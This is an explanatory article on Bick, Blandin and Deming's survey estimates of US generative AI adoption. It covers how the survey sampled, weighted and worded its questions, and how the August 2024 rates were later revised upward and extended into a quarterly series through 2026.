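# Headline adoption rates in Bick, Blandin and Deming's "The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI"

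## The paper and the people it surveyed

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reports that 39.4 percent of US adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2024, whether for their job, outside it, or both. This is the overall adoption rate. The work adoption rate, which is the share of employed adults in that age group who used it for their job, was 28.0 percent. Respondents read a definition of generative AI as AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts.

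Alexander Bick is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Adam Blandin teaches economics at Vanderbilt University, and David Deming is a professor at Harvard. They released the paper in September 2024 as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. Their short summary for general readers, the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), gives the rate of generative AI use at work as 28.1 percent, while the paper gives 28.0.

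The paper has several versions with different numbers. The original version of September 2024 uses only the August 2024 survey. For the February 2025 revision, Bick, Blandin and Deming pooled that survey with a second one from November 2024. In the published article, which *Management Science* put online in January 2026, they raised the August 2024 rates to 44.6 and 33.3 percent because an experiment had shown that their opening question missed some users. The version in the St. Louis Fed's working paper series now gives overall use in late 2024 as 45 percent, so a reader who looks up "the 2024 paper" may not find the figure of 39.4 percent.

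Bick, Blandin and Deming wanted to fill a gap left by other surveys from early 2024, which covered either people's use of ChatGPT alone or what firms had officially adopted. Deming said in Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs* that he had read many claims that the technology was mostly hype and many that it was the next big thing, and wanted to know where the truth lay. The authors also wanted a figure they could compare with the early years of the personal computer and the internet, which shaped their survey because the US government had been asking about computers since 1984 in a survey they could copy.

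### The Real-Time Population Survey

That government survey is the Current Population Survey (CPS), which the Census Bureau conducts monthly for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It covers roughly 60,000 households and is the source of the official unemployment rate. The copy is the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), an online survey of adults aged 18 to 64 that Bick and Blandin started in 2020. In the first weeks of the pandemic, official labor data were arriving too slowly and policymakers "were flying blind", as Blandin put it in VCU News' *How a VCU economist’s project provided essential data early in the pandemic* (2021).

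In *Employer Reallocation During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Bick and Blandin (2022) call their method "scaffolding". They reused the CPS questions on demographics and work, word for word where practical, and left out enough of the others to make room for their own. Anyone can then compare the two surveys on whatever both measure.

The RPS has to copy the CPS questions closely. In the first RPS waves, Bick and Blandin had swapped two of them, asking people whether they had a job and then whether they had worked for pay. Before weighting, the RPS employment rate was about ten percentage points below the CPS rate. They tested both orders in July 2020, and the CPS order raised the employment rate from 57.7 to 61.9 percent. Some people who work for pay evidently do not think of it as having a job. The RPS has used the CPS order ever since, so "employed" in the 28.0 percent figure has close to its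 official meaning, which is that the person did some work for pay or profit in the previous week, or had a job and was temporarily away from it.

### Who answered in August 2024

The two surveys differ most in how they find people. The CPS draws households at random. For the RPS, the survey company Qualtrics invites people who have signed up online to take paid surveys. Qualtrics pools the panels of several partner companies, about 15 million people in all, and Bick, Blandin and Deming acknowledge that this pool is not a random sample of the population. In August 2024 they paid $6.90 per completed survey, of which the respondent received 30 to 50 percent. The median respondent took ten and a half minutes to finish.

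The researchers set quotas, or target shares of the sample, for gender, age, race and ethnicity, education, marital status, number of children, region and household income, and Qualtrics aims its invitations to fill them. Responses come in fast at first and slow down as the easy quotas fill. In the pandemic waves, Bick and Blandin often told Qualtrics to ignore some quotas once only about five percent of the sample was missing, so a finished sample can still be some way off its targets.

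Data collection began in the same week as the August CPS. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) report in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that responses usually arrive within two weeks, one of which overlaps the week the CPS asks about.

The August survey received 5,014 responses, after a June pilot with 2,551. The overall adoption rate is based on 4,682 of the August respondents, and the work adoption rate on 3,216 employed respondents. The authors dropped 33 people who gave a military industry or occupation, because the comparison figures from the CPS cover only civilians, and 9 who said they were employed but gave their occupation as homemaker, retired or unemployed. Another 112 had no usable occupation code, and 157 were employed but gave no information on AI use at work in the previous week, almost all because they had been away from work. These groups make up 311 of the 332 August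 respondents left out of the overall rate. Excluding the 157 means that the work rate in effect describes employed people who worked that week.

Paid volunteers have an incentive to click through quickly. In the February 2025 revision, Bick and colleagues describe two automatic checks. One removes anyone who finishes in less than half the median time recorded in a small trial launch. The other asks respondents to commit to thoughtful and honest answers, and removes anyone who refuses or "can't promise either way". Qualtrics staff then look through the completed responses and discard suspicious ones. The share they discard is unclear. Bick and colleagues give 1 to 3 percent in the revision but around 10 percent in the appendix to the published article. They also read the free-text answers about industry for signs of bots, and found fewer than ten in each survey.

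### Weighting

Even with quotas, the August sample did not look like the country. The original version sets it beside the CPS for the same month, before any weighting:

| Share of adults aged 18 to 64, August 2024 (percent) | CPS | RPS, unweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 24 | 14.9 | 8.1 |
| High school education or less | 37.5 | 32.4 |
| Bachelor's or graduate degree | 36.9 | 40.8 |
| Household income of $50,000 or less | 25.8 | 32.7 |
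| Unemployed | 3.4 | 8.7 |

The sample was least accurate for young adults, whose share of it was little more than half their share of the population. Younger people and graduates both use generative AI more than average in these data, so having too few young people lowered the raw adoption rate, while having too many graduates raised it. There is no reason to expect such errors to cancel, so Bick, Blandin and Deming corrected them by weighting, or counting some respondents more and others less until the sample matched known population shares.

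Suppose a sample of 100 people contains 10 young adults, 6 of whom use AI, and 90 older adults, 27 of whom do. The raw rate is 33 percent. If young adults are 20 percent of the population according to the census, each young respondent should count twice and each older one about 0.89 times (80/90). The weighted number of users is then 12 plus 24, so the rate rises to 36 percent without any change in people's answers.

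With many traits, the calculation takes repeated rounds, because correcting the age shares disturbs the education shares, and correcting those disturbs the age shares again. The procedure, called raking, repeats the adjustments until all the shares fit at once. Bick, Blandin and Deming matched the August sample to the CPS on 48 statistics with 295 categories in total. For example, gender is one statistic with two categories, and gender crossed with six levels of education is another with twelve. The statistics cover the quota traits, mostly in finer divisions, and employment status, both overall and within demographic groups.

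The weighting also includes occupation, which matters a good deal for the work rate. Managers were the most conspicuously overrepresented group in the raw sample. In the paper's original version, 49.0 percent of employed managers used generative AI for work in August 2024, compared with 28.0 percent of all employed respondents. Without occupation weights, the surplus of managers would have raised the headline work rate.

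The drawback of weighting the survey is that some respondents count heavily. The 18-to-24 group had about 400 respondents, and each counts about 1.8 times on average.

### How well the sample matches on other traits

Weighting makes the sample match the CPS on the traits used in the weights, so the informative tests use other traits. The authors compared usual weekly earnings and found the RPS distribution close to the CPS one before weighting and closer after. The correlation between the two surveys' industry shares was 0.88 before weighting and 0.91 after. Bick and Blandin had earlier found that the RPS tracked the CPS well through the pandemic. The RPS estimate of the share of adults at work differed from the CPS figure by 1.0 percentage point on average, compared with 4.3 points for the Understanding America Study, a university panel that, unlike the RPS, recruits by random sampling.

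This is decent evidence, but it has some weaknesses. The earnings comparison excludes anyone below the federal minimum wage or above the CPS reporting cap of $3,960 a week. In the RPS, 8.0 percent of earners were below the minimum and 11.3 percent were above the cap, compared with 1.1 and 3.3 percent in the CPS. So the surveys match in the middle of the distribution, but at the ends the RPS has either too many very low and very high earners or too many wrong answers.

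The authors compared the college majors of RPS graduates with those in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey and found a correlation of 0.80, which weighting raised only to 0.81. The most overrepresented field was computing, mathematics and statistics. In the original version of the paper, 46.0 percent of employed graduates with science, technology, engineering or mathematics majors used generative AI at work in August 2024, compared with 22.4 percent of those who had majored in any field other than these, business, economics and communication. The occupation weights presumably correct part of this imbalance, since many computing graduates hold computing jobs, but a sample can match the country on education and still lean toward technical people.

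When the authors call the survey "nationally representative", they mean that the weighted sample matches the CPS on the listed traits, not that every American adult had a known chance of selection, which is what survey statisticians usually want the phrase to mean. Cornesse, Blom and colleagues explain that statistical theory gives grounds for trusting results from a random sample, whereas inference from volunteers depends entirely on the model that links them to everyone else. The model here is that a volunteer and a non-volunteer of the same age, education, occupation and so on are equally likely to use AI. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), quoted in Langer's *Opt-in Online Research* (2026), is stricter and says that researchers with volunteer panels should avoid claims of representativeness altogether.

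Weighting cannot remove differences on traits it does not use, or bring in people whom the panel never reaches. OPRE (2024), a US government research office, points out that adults without internet access cannot join such a panel, and that they are probably a small part of the larger group who would never join one. Bick and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that their samples could still suffer from selection on unobserved characteristics. The most important concern here is that people who take online surveys may also be keener on AI, and settling it requires outside surveys.

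### Sampling error

The adoption rates are also uncertain because they come from samples. The rough margins below are new calculations from the published sample sizes, not the paper's own figures. For a simple random sample of n people in which a share p says yes, the 95 percent margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.394 and n = 4,682, the margin for the overall rate is 1.4 percentage points either side, or roughly 38.0 to 40.8 percent. With p = 0.280 and n = 3,216, the margin for the work rate is about 1.55 points either side, or roughly 26.4 to 29.6 percent.

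The true margins are somewhat wider, because counting some people nearly twice makes the estimates less precise than the sample size suggests. If, for illustration, the weights raised the variance by half, the margins would grow to about 1.7 and 1.9 points.

Survey researchers disagree about whether to state such margins for volunteer samples at all. AAPOR (2016) lists the simple random sample formula among four common ways of expressing precision for them, while the AAPOR text that Langer quotes calls a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample misleading. The margins do indicate how far the rates might move if the authors sampled the same panel again in the same way. They had done nearly that in the June 2024 pilot, for which the original version of the paper reports rates of 38.0 percent overall (2,354 respondents) and 25.6 percent at work (1,576 employed respondents). They found that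 the rise in work use between June and August was not statistically different from zero.

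## What counts as use, at work, weekly and daily

The rates of 39.4 and 28.0 percent come from yes-or-no questions that specify no amount of use or time period. The weekly and daily rates come from follow-up questions that went only to people who answered yes.

### The questions in order

In the August 2024 survey, the section on generative AI follows the one on employment. It opens with a definition of the term and gives three examples: ChatGPT and Gemini, which are chatbots from OpenAI and Google, and Midjourney, which makes images. In the original version of the paper, Bick and colleagues explain that they left out terms such as "large language model" because these seemed too technical and because they wanted to cover other methods. They named products because some people know them better than the general concept.

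The survey asks respondents whether they had heard of generative AI before taking it. Those who answer no skip all the other AI questions and count as non-users, which the authors later found lowered the adoption rates.

Respondents who have heard of generative AI next answer the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", which is modelled on the CPS question about computers. The only possible answers are yes and no. Those who answer no go straight to the question about use outside their job.

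A respondent who answers yes then reports how often she used generative AI for work in the previous week. In the February 2025 revision, Bick and colleagues list the August options as every workday, some but not all workdays, and no days. If she picks no days, she answers another question about the past four weeks. She also reports how long she spent "actively using" generative AI on the days she used it, which products she used, and which job tasks it helped with.

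The last question, "Do you use Generative AI outside your job?", has similar follow-ups. The CPS had asked about computers "at home", but Bick and colleagues changed the phrase because many people now work from home and many use AI on a phone away from home. People without a job see only "Do you use Generative AI?", and a yes counts as use outside work. A student with no job who drafts essays with ChatGPT therefore counts as a user outside work, as does an unemployed person who writes job applications with it.

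Anyone who answers yes to either question counts as a user in the overall adoption rate. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) still apply that rule in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, a quarterly series in the St. Louis Fed's public database.

The survey question was "do you use", not "have you ever used", so someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave it up should have answered no. The wording of some summaries obscures this. In the abstract of the original version, Bick and colleagues write that 39 percent of the working-age population "used" generative AI in August 2024, and NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), a summary for general readers, has "had used". A reader could easily take either to mean that these people had tried it at least once. The abstract of the published article has "uses", which fits the question better.

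### The August 2024 rates

These are the rates in the original version, before any correction for the awareness question:

| August 2024, original version (percent) | Use it | Used it in the previous week | Used it every day of the previous week | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 39.4 | 32.0 | 10.9 | All respondents (4,682) |
| For work | 28.0 | 24.2 | 10.6 | Employed respondents (3,216) |
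| Outside work | 32.7 | 25.9 | 6.4 | All respondents (4,682) |

Each column includes the people in the columns to its right, so the 24.2 percent who used generative AI for work in the previous week include the 10.6 percent who used it daily. In the work row, "every day" means every workday.

In the text of their results section, Bick and colleagues mistakenly swap the two daily figures, giving 10.6 percent as the overall rate and 10.9 percent as the rate for work. Their main chart shows 10.9 percent overall and 10.6 percent for work, as in the table. Their introduction, their St. Louis Fed summary and NBER also give 10.6 percent for daily use at work. The two rates are close but have different denominators, so 10.6 percent of workers is only about 7.9 percent of all adults aged 18 to 64.

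The abstract's "nearly one in nine" refers to the same 10.6 percent, which is the share of workers, not of all adults, who used generative AI every workday. Exactly one in nine would be 11.1 percent.

Rounding probably explains some other small discrepancies. The chart splits each bar into daily users, people who used generative AI on some days of the previous week, and those who did not use it that week. For work, these parts are 10.6, 13.6 and 3.9 percent, which add up to 28.1 percent, the figure in the St. Louis Fed summary. The parts for use outside work add up to 32.6 percent, which also matches the summary. The parts of the overall bar add up to 39.5 percent, a figure that appears once in the paper's introduction.

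In a June 2024 pilot, the authors asked a separate sample largely the same questions, which provides a useful check on whether the August rates were stable. In the paper's original version, the pilot rates were 38.0 percent overall, 25.6 percent for work among the employed, and 33.3 percent outside work. Weekly work use was 22.3 percent. The work rate changed the most by August, rising 2.4 points. Under the simple formula for random samples, chance alone could produce a gap of about 2.7 points between samples of these sizes.

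The daily rates were less steady. Between June and August, daily work use fell from 11.8 to 10.6 percent of the employed, which could easily be chance. Daily use outside work fell from 8.7 to 6.4 percent of all respondents, a drop of 2.3 points, when chance would normally account for only about 1.3. A difference between the two samples, or one of the small changes to the survey after the pilot, seems a more likely cause than a quarter of daily users giving up the habit in two months while the other rates hardly moved. The daily rates therefore deserve somewhat less confidence than the headline ones.

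### Why the rates cannot be added

The rates for using generative AI at work (28.0 percent) and outside work (32.7 percent) add up to 60.7 percent, far more than the overall rate of 39.4 percent. This is because many people use it in both settings, and because the work rate is a share of workers while the other is a share of all adults.

The published figures imply that about 14.1 percent of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI both at work and outside work. In the August 2024 CPS, 74.2 percent of this age group were employed, so the 28.0 percent of workers who used it at work were about 20.8 percent of all adults in the group. Adding the 32.7 percent who used it outside work gives 53.5 percent. Only 39.4 percent used it at all, so the other 14.1 points are people counted twice.

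| Adults aged 18 to 64, August 2024 | Approximate share (percent) |
|---|---|
| Used it both for work and outside work | 14 |
| Used it only for work | 7 |
| Used it only outside work | 19 |
| Did not use it | 61 |

The paper does not report the shares in this table, which are approximate calculations from the original version's rates. They add up to 101 percent because of rounding. Excluding workers who were absent in the survey week lowers the employed share of the sample to about 73 percent, but the overlap still rounds to 14 percent.

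About two-thirds of the people who used generative AI for work also used it in their own time. But the largest group of users used it only outside work, and many of them had no job. Roughly one in five working-age adults used it for a job, so a headline such as "four in ten Americans use AI at work" would overstate the share by a factor of about two.

### Hard cases

The wording "do you use" leaves respondents to decide how recent their use has to be. A worker who last used ChatGPT for her job three weeks ago can truthfully say that she uses it, so she counts in the 28.0 percent who use generative AI for work but not in the 24.2 percent who used it for work in the previous week. The original version reports that 3.9 percent of the employed had used it for work but not in the previous week, and does not break this group down by how long ago they last used it.

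A rough division is still possible, because Bick and colleagues report the time people spent on AI per day both for separate groups of work users and for all of them together. The share who spent an hour or more was 41.8 percent among daily users, 15.4 percent among those who used it on some workdays, and 6.7 percent among those who had used it in the past four weeks but not the past week. For all of them together it was 25.1 percent. That last figure is an average of the other three, weighted by the size of each group. If x is the percentage of workers who had used it in the past four weeks but not the past week, then

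(10.6 × 41.8 + 13.6 × 15.4 + 6.7x) / (24.2 + x) = 25.1

which gives an x of about 2.5. Repeating the calculation with the shares who spent less than 15 minutes gives the same answer. So about 1.4 percent of workers (3.9 minus 2.5) said they used generative AI for their job but apparently had not done so for more than four weeks. Under a stricter definition that required use in the past four weeks, the work rate would fall from 28.0 to about 26.7 percent. The same method lowers the rate outside work from 32.7 to about 30.2 percent. The vagueness of "do you use" therefore adds a little to the headline rates, but they are not full of people who tried a chatbot once.

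Someone who asked Gemini a single work question on Tuesday counts as a weekly user, and so does someone who relied on it four days out of five. The August survey data cannot separate the two. For November 2024, Bick and colleagues reported in the February 2025 revision that 6.3 percent of workers had used generative AI on exactly one day of the previous week and 7.8 percent on more than one day but not every workday.

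A person counts as a daily user at work if they use AI every day they work. A tutor who works two days a week and uses AI on both is a daily user, while an analyst who uses it on four of her five workdays is not. Outside work, the standard is every day of the week, which most people would find harder to meet. This difference probably accounts for part of Bick, Blandin and Deming's finding that use outside work is more common but less intensive than use on the job. In August 2024, 38 percent of people who used AI at work were daily users, compared with 20 percent of those who used it outside work.

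The work rate covers only main jobs, so it misses some paid use. People with two jobs answer for the main one, defined as in the CPS as the job where they normally work the most hours. Suppose a bookkeeper never uses AI at her 30-hour job but makes posters with Midjourney in a 10-hour second job. She should answer no to the work question. The other question asks about use "outside your job", which literally covers her second job, so she may well answer yes and count as a user outside work, even though she is paid for the posters.

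Bick and colleagues left out workers who were away from work in the survey week because, as they explain in the online appendix to the published article, these workers cannot have used AI at work that week. They made up about 4 percent of the employed in the August CPS. Counting them as non-users would have lowered weekly work use from 24.2 to roughly 23.2 percent, even though some of them presumably use AI whenever they are at work.

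The hardest case is someone who uses generative AI without recognizing it. An office worker may accept a sentence that her email program suggests and never think of it as AI. She would answer no, and she would never see the list of products that might correct her, because it is shown only to people who answer yes. Still, 13.6 percent of all respondents in August 2024 did report using AI built into other software, such as Microsoft Copilot, compared with 28.5 percent for ChatGPT and 16.3 percent for Gemini. In their 2026 paper, Bick and colleagues give automatic writing suggestions as an example of use that respondents may overlook, and they treat their estimates as a lower bound for this reason.

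Unrecognized use would make the rates too low, but other errors could push them up, for instance if respondents mistook an ordinary search engine or voice assistant for generative AI. The rates are best read as the share of people who say they knowingly use generative AI.

### How much time "use" involved

Even a daily user may spend only a few minutes a day with the technology. The original version gives the time that users spent on it per day, on the days they used it for work:

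| Work users, August 2024 (percent) | Under 15 minutes | 15 to 59 minutes | An hour or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work users | 23.4 | 51.5 | 25.1 |
| Used it every workday last week | 14.2 | 44.0 | 41.8 |
| Used it on some workdays last week | 25.6 | 59.0 | 15.4 |
| Used it in the past four weeks, but not last week | 50.9 | 42.4 | 6.7 |

The denominator is now people who use generative AI for work, not all workers. Daily users made up 10.6 percent of workers, and 41.8 percent of those spent an hour or more on it, so about 4.4 percent of workers used it for at least an hour every workday. Sessions outside work were shorter, with 35.3 percent of users spending under 15 minutes and 15.4 percent an hour or more.

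Bick and colleagues combined these answers with the hours people had worked to estimate the share of all US work time that involved generative AI. Because respondents chose ranges rather than exact times, they calculated a lowest and a highest possible figure for each person. For example, someone might have worked 40 hours over five days and reported using AI on some of those days, for between 15 minutes and an hour per day. Her use could range from 15 minutes on one day, or 0.6 percent of her hours, to 59 minutes on each of four days, or 9.8 percent. The 76 percent of workers who had not used AI in the previous week counted as zero.

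Workers, including those who didn't use generative AI, spent an estimated 0.5 to 3.5 percent of their total work hours using it in August 2024. For the 24.2 percent who had used it at work in the previous week, this averages about 50 minutes to just under six hours of a 40-hour week. The range is wide because the survey's answer options were coarse, and the figures rely on people's own estimates of their time.

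In November 2024, Bick and colleagues split the option "more than an hour" into one to four hours and more than four. In their February 2025 revision, they put the share of work hours spent using AI in November at 1.3 to 5.4 percent. This was higher than in August, although fewer workers had used AI in the previous week (21.7 percent). Part of the increase may come from the new options, since people often take the middle of a list as the normal amount. In the 2026 paper, they leave the August 2024 answers out of their time series because they are not comparable with later ones.

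As use has grown, the share of workers who use generative AI has remained much larger than the share of work hours it assists. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) puts the work adoption rate at 45.2 percent of employed adults in the second quarter of 2026. For the same quarter, the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts weekly work use at 39.2 percent of employed adults and the share of work hours assisted by generative AI at 6.3 percent. These series include the later correction, so the comparable August 2024 figure for weekly use is 28.2 percent, not the original 24.2 percent.

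## Why the authors raised the August 2024 figures

Bick and colleagues raised their August 2024 estimate of overall AI use from 39.4 to 44.6 percent of adults aged 18 to 64, and their estimate of use at work from 28.0 to 33.3 percent of employed adults. They did this by reweighting the responses they already had, using the results of an August 2025 experiment. The published article also keeps 22 more of the August 2024 respondents than the original version did, but even if all 22 used AI at work, they would add only half a percentage point to the work rate.

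### The August 2025 experiment

Every earlier wave had first asked respondents whether they had heard of generative AI and counted those who said "no" as non-users. In the August 2025 wave, Bick and colleagues randomly divided respondents into two groups. One group got the questions in the old order. The other went straight to the questions about use, and people who said they did not use generative AI then saw a list of possible reasons, including that they had not heard of it.

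Among respondents given the old question order, 79.6 percent said they had heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4 percent of those given the new order. Respondents were assigned to an order at random, so the 8.8-point gap must come from either the question order or chance, and it is too big to be chance. Each recent wave has about 5,000 respondents, according to Bick and colleagues. If the two groups were of equal size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about two points.

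Respondents who said they had not heard of generative AI were counted as non-users, so wrong denials under the old order lowered the adoption rate only if they came from users. If they had all come from users, the overall rate would have been almost nine points too low. Bick and colleagues found that among respondents who had heard of generative AI, a similar share used it in both groups. The people missed by the old order were therefore a mixture of users and non-users, in about the same proportions as everyone else who knew of the technology. The pattern was similar for people with and without jobs, and for use at work and at home.

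Some respondents who use ChatGPT said they had never heard of generative AI. Bick and colleagues suggest that some of them may have guessed that answering "no" would lead to fewer questions. This is plausible because the survey pays people per completed questionnaire, however long they take.

Some respondents may also have misunderstood the awareness question. Someone who used ChatGPT every day but had never met the phrase "generative AI" could truthfully answer no. In the new order, she would say yes to the question about use because she had just read the definition. But this would happen only to users, so the share of aware respondents who reported use should have been noticeably higher in the new order. The authors found that it was similar, so haste fits the results better, at least as the main cause.

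If haste led some users to say they did not use generative AI, it may still do so under the new question order. Respondents who say they do not use it have to give a reason, but they still skip the questions about products, tasks and time. The corrected rates could therefore still be somewhat low.

### Carrying the correction back to 2024

The experiment measured the bias in August 2025. To apply the result to people who had answered a year earlier, Bick and colleagues used a second round of weighting, on top of the ordinary weights that match the sample to the CPS.

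Suppose 50 percent of a group say they use generative AI when the questions are in the old order, and 55 percent when they are in the new order. Weighting each user in the old order by 1.1 and each non-user by 0.9 raises the 50 percent to 55. If 40 out of 100 people from the same group said they were users in 2024, these weights count the users as 44 people and the non-users as 54, so the adoption rate rises from 40 to 44.9 percent (44/98).

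Bick and colleagues calculated such weights by gender, age, education, employment status, and use at work and at home. They applied the weights to every 2024 respondent, since all of them had answered the questions in the old order.

A simpler correction would multiply each rate by 88.4/79.6, or about 1.11, assuming that use rises in proportion to awareness. The table compares the results with the published figures.

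| August 2024 (percent) | Original version | Multiplied by 1.11 | Published article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall adoption | 39.4 | 43.8 | 44.6 |
| Work adoption | 28.0 | 31.1 | 33.3 |
| Use outside work | 32.7 | 36.3 | 36.0 |
| Weekly work use | 24.2 | 26.9 | 28.2 |
| Daily work use | 10.6 | 11.8 | 12.1 |

The shortcut comes close for most of the rates, which is reassuring, but it falls 2.2 points short for work adoption.

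For the overall rate, the gap of 0.8 points seems to come from the method. Weighting changes the ratio of users to non-users, and this has a larger effect than multiplying the rate when the rate is lower to begin with. The corrected overall rate for August 2025 is 54.5 percent, and dividing by 1.11 suggests that the old order gave about 49.1. To get from 49.1 to 54.5, each user has to count about 1.24 times as much as each non-user. Applying that to the August 2024 figures gives

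(39.4 × 1.24) / (39.4 × 1.24 + 60.6) = 44.6 percent

which is the published rate.

The same steps give about 31.4 percent for work adoption, so the awareness result leaves almost two points of the published 33.3 percent unexplained. The most likely reason is that the group with the new order by chance reported more use at work than the difference in awareness implies. Each wave has about 3,700 employed respondents, and with half of them in each group, the measured difference in work use is uncertain by roughly three points either way. The weights carry any such chance difference into the 2024 figures.

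The June 2024 pilot gives a stronger reason for the same doubt. Its work rate is 25.6 percent in the original version and 32.9 percent in the published appendix, but the steps above would raise it only to about 28.8 percent. The corrected work rate for August 2024 is therefore less certain than the corrected overall rate, and anything from about 31 to 33 percent would be consistent with the experiment.

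### Was the bias the same a year earlier?

The correction assumes that people denied having heard of generative AI about as often in August 2024 as in August 2025. In support, Bick and colleagues report that the awareness rate was 79.4 percent in August 2024 and 79.6 percent a year later among respondents who got the old order, with no trend in the waves between.

This is good evidence but not proof, because the survey records only what people said about their awareness. Overall adoption rose by ten points during that year, so one might expect awareness to have risen too. If only 84 percent of respondents had really heard of the technology in August 2024, then 4.6 percent wrongly said they hadn't, about half the share in the experiment, and the shortcut would put overall adoption at 41.7 percent.

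But that explanation only works if false denials nearly doubled in a year, by just enough to hide the growth in awareness, which would be quite a coincidence. People who take paid surveys had presumably learned long before 2024 that answering "no" tends to shorten them.

In the February 2025 revision, however, 74.5 percent of respondents in the pooled August and November 2024 surveys had heard of generative AI. If the August figure was 79.4 percent, the November figure would have to be about 70 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that awareness showed no trend. The two figures may come from different weights or samples, but neither version explains the difference. If 74.5 percent is the better figure, reported awareness rose by about five points before the experiment, which weakens the argument that the bias was stable.

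### Leaving out how often people use it

The correction also assumes that the missing users used generative AI as often as other users did. Bick and colleagues left frequency out of the weights because splitting each demographic group into daily and less frequent users would have made some groups too small. They report very similar results when they include frequency alongside one demographic trait at a time.

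The daily rate depends on this assumption much more than the headline rates do. The correction added 5.3 points to work adoption. If none of those extra users had used AI every workday, daily work use would have stayed at 10.6 percent, and if all of them had, it would have been 15.9 percent. The published figure of 12.1 percent is near the bottom of that range because the correction assigned the extra users roughly the same mix of habits as the other users. People who rush through surveys might use labor-saving technology heavily or hardly at all, and the experiment gives little reason to prefer either guess.

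The correction changed the estimated number of users much more than the estimates of how often and how long they used AI. Among people who used AI for work in August 2024, the share who used it daily was 38 percent before the correction and 36 percent after it. The share who spent at least an hour a day on AI, on the days they used it, stayed at 25.1 percent.

### Which version has which figure

Before the correction, the February 2025 revision had already changed most of the headline figures by adding the November 2024 survey. The overall rates in the table are percentages of all adults aged 18 to 64, and the other rates are percentages of employed adults.

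| Version | Survey months | Overall | Work | Weekly work | Daily work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original version, September 2024 | August 2024 | 39.4 | 28.0 | 24.2 | 10.6 |
| February 2025 revision | August and November 2024, pooled | 39.6 | 26.5 | 22.9 | 9.0 |
| Published article, January 2026 | August and November 2024, pooled and corrected | 45 | about 32 | 27 | 10 |
| Published article, appendix | August 2024, corrected | 44.6 | 33.3 | 28.2 | 12.1 |
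| Published article, appendix | November 2024, corrected | 46.3 | 31.0 | 26.4 | 9.1 |

The published article's abstract gives the overall, weekly and daily rates but no work adoption rate. The "about 32" is an average of the two corrected months, weighted by sample size.

Pooling raised the overall rate by only 0.2 points but lowered the work rate from 28.0 to 26.5 percent, because fewer workers reported using AI in November than in August. The correction then added about six points to the overall rate and five to six points to the work rate.

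The authors revised the August 2024 figure for daily work use upward, from 10.6 percent in the original version to 12.1 percent. The published abstract gives 10 percent because it averages in the lower November figure, which nearly cancels out the revision.

Bick and colleagues also raised their estimate of the share of US work hours that AI assists, from 1–5 percent in the February 2025 revision to 1–7 percent in the published article. They put the time saved at 1.4 percent of work hours in both abstracts, which is a little odd given that their estimate of the number of users rose by about a fifth.

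The corrected figures appeared before the journal article did. On their project page, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) gave the abstract of a June 2025 draft that still put overall adoption at "nearly 40%". The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* (2025), an article dated October 8, gave the same figure for August 2024. On October 27, Bick and colleagues issued a revised working paper that put overall adoption in late 2024 at 45 percent. For most of October 2025, readers would have found only the old figure at the St. Louis Fed, where one of the authors works, although the experiment was already complete.

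### The series up to 2026

*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) announced a public tracker with quarterly updates. The St. Louis Fed's database carries the same figures. In the table, the overall rates come from Bick and colleagues' series on all working-age adults, and the work rates come from their series on employed adults.

| Quarter | Overall adoption (percent of adults aged 18 to 64) | Work adoption (percent of employed adults aged 18 to 64) |
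|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 (August) | 44.6 | 33.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 (November) | 46.3 | 31.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | 48.0 | 32.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | 51.9 | 35.1 |
| Third quarter 2025 (August) | 54.5 | 37.4 |
| Fourth quarter 2025 (November) | 55.9 | 40.7 |
| First quarter 2026 (February) | 57.9 | 43.4 |
| Second quarter 2026 (May) | 61.8 | 45.2 |

Overall adoption rose in every quarter. Work adoption fell by 2.3 percentage points between August and November 2024, about as much as chance could produce with samples of this size. It did not pass its August 2024 level until the second quarter of 2025, and has since grown by two to three and a half points a quarter.

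In a newer wave, from August 2026, Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* reports overall adoption of 60.8 percent. That is one point lower than in May, a difference well within the range of chance. The work figure is harder to interpret because the tracker reports that 40.5 percent of employed respondents use generative AI for work, while a comparison with personal computers on the same page, also dated August 2026, puts adoption at work at about 44 percent.

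The 40.5 percent could in principle be weekly use, which was 39.2 percent in the second quarter. But the tracker's work figure for May, reported by Nordqvist (2026) in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work*, was the work adoption rate, 45.2 percent. If the August figure measures the same thing, work adoption fell 4.7 points in three months, about twice what chance would normally account for. The tracker's estimate of the share of work hours spent using AI also fell, from 6.3 to 5.3 percent, which makes a real decline more believable. Until the two work figures for August agree, 45.2 percent for the second quarter of 2026 is safer to quote.

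### Mixing the versions

Every figure in the quarterly series is comparable with the corrected August 2024 rates of 44.6 and 33.3 percent. Comparing a later figure with the original 39.4 or 28.0 percent makes growth look faster than it was.

| Change from August 2024 to August 2025 (percentage points) | Corrected start | Original start |
|---|---|---|
| Overall adoption | 9.9 (44.6 to 54.5) | 15.1 (39.4 to 54.5) |
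| Work adoption | 4.1 (33.3 to 37.4) | 9.4 (28.0 to 37.4) |

The mistake inflates overall growth by half and more than doubles growth at work. The extra five points in both cases are people whom the survey missed in 2024 and counted in 2025. In their November 2025 post, Bick and colleagues correctly report that overall adoption rose 10 points in 12 months, to 54.6 percent, since revised to 54.5. Their September 2026 column, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, also uses the corrected August 2024 rates, with overall adoption rising from 45 to 62 percent by May 2026 and work adoption from 33 to 45 percent.

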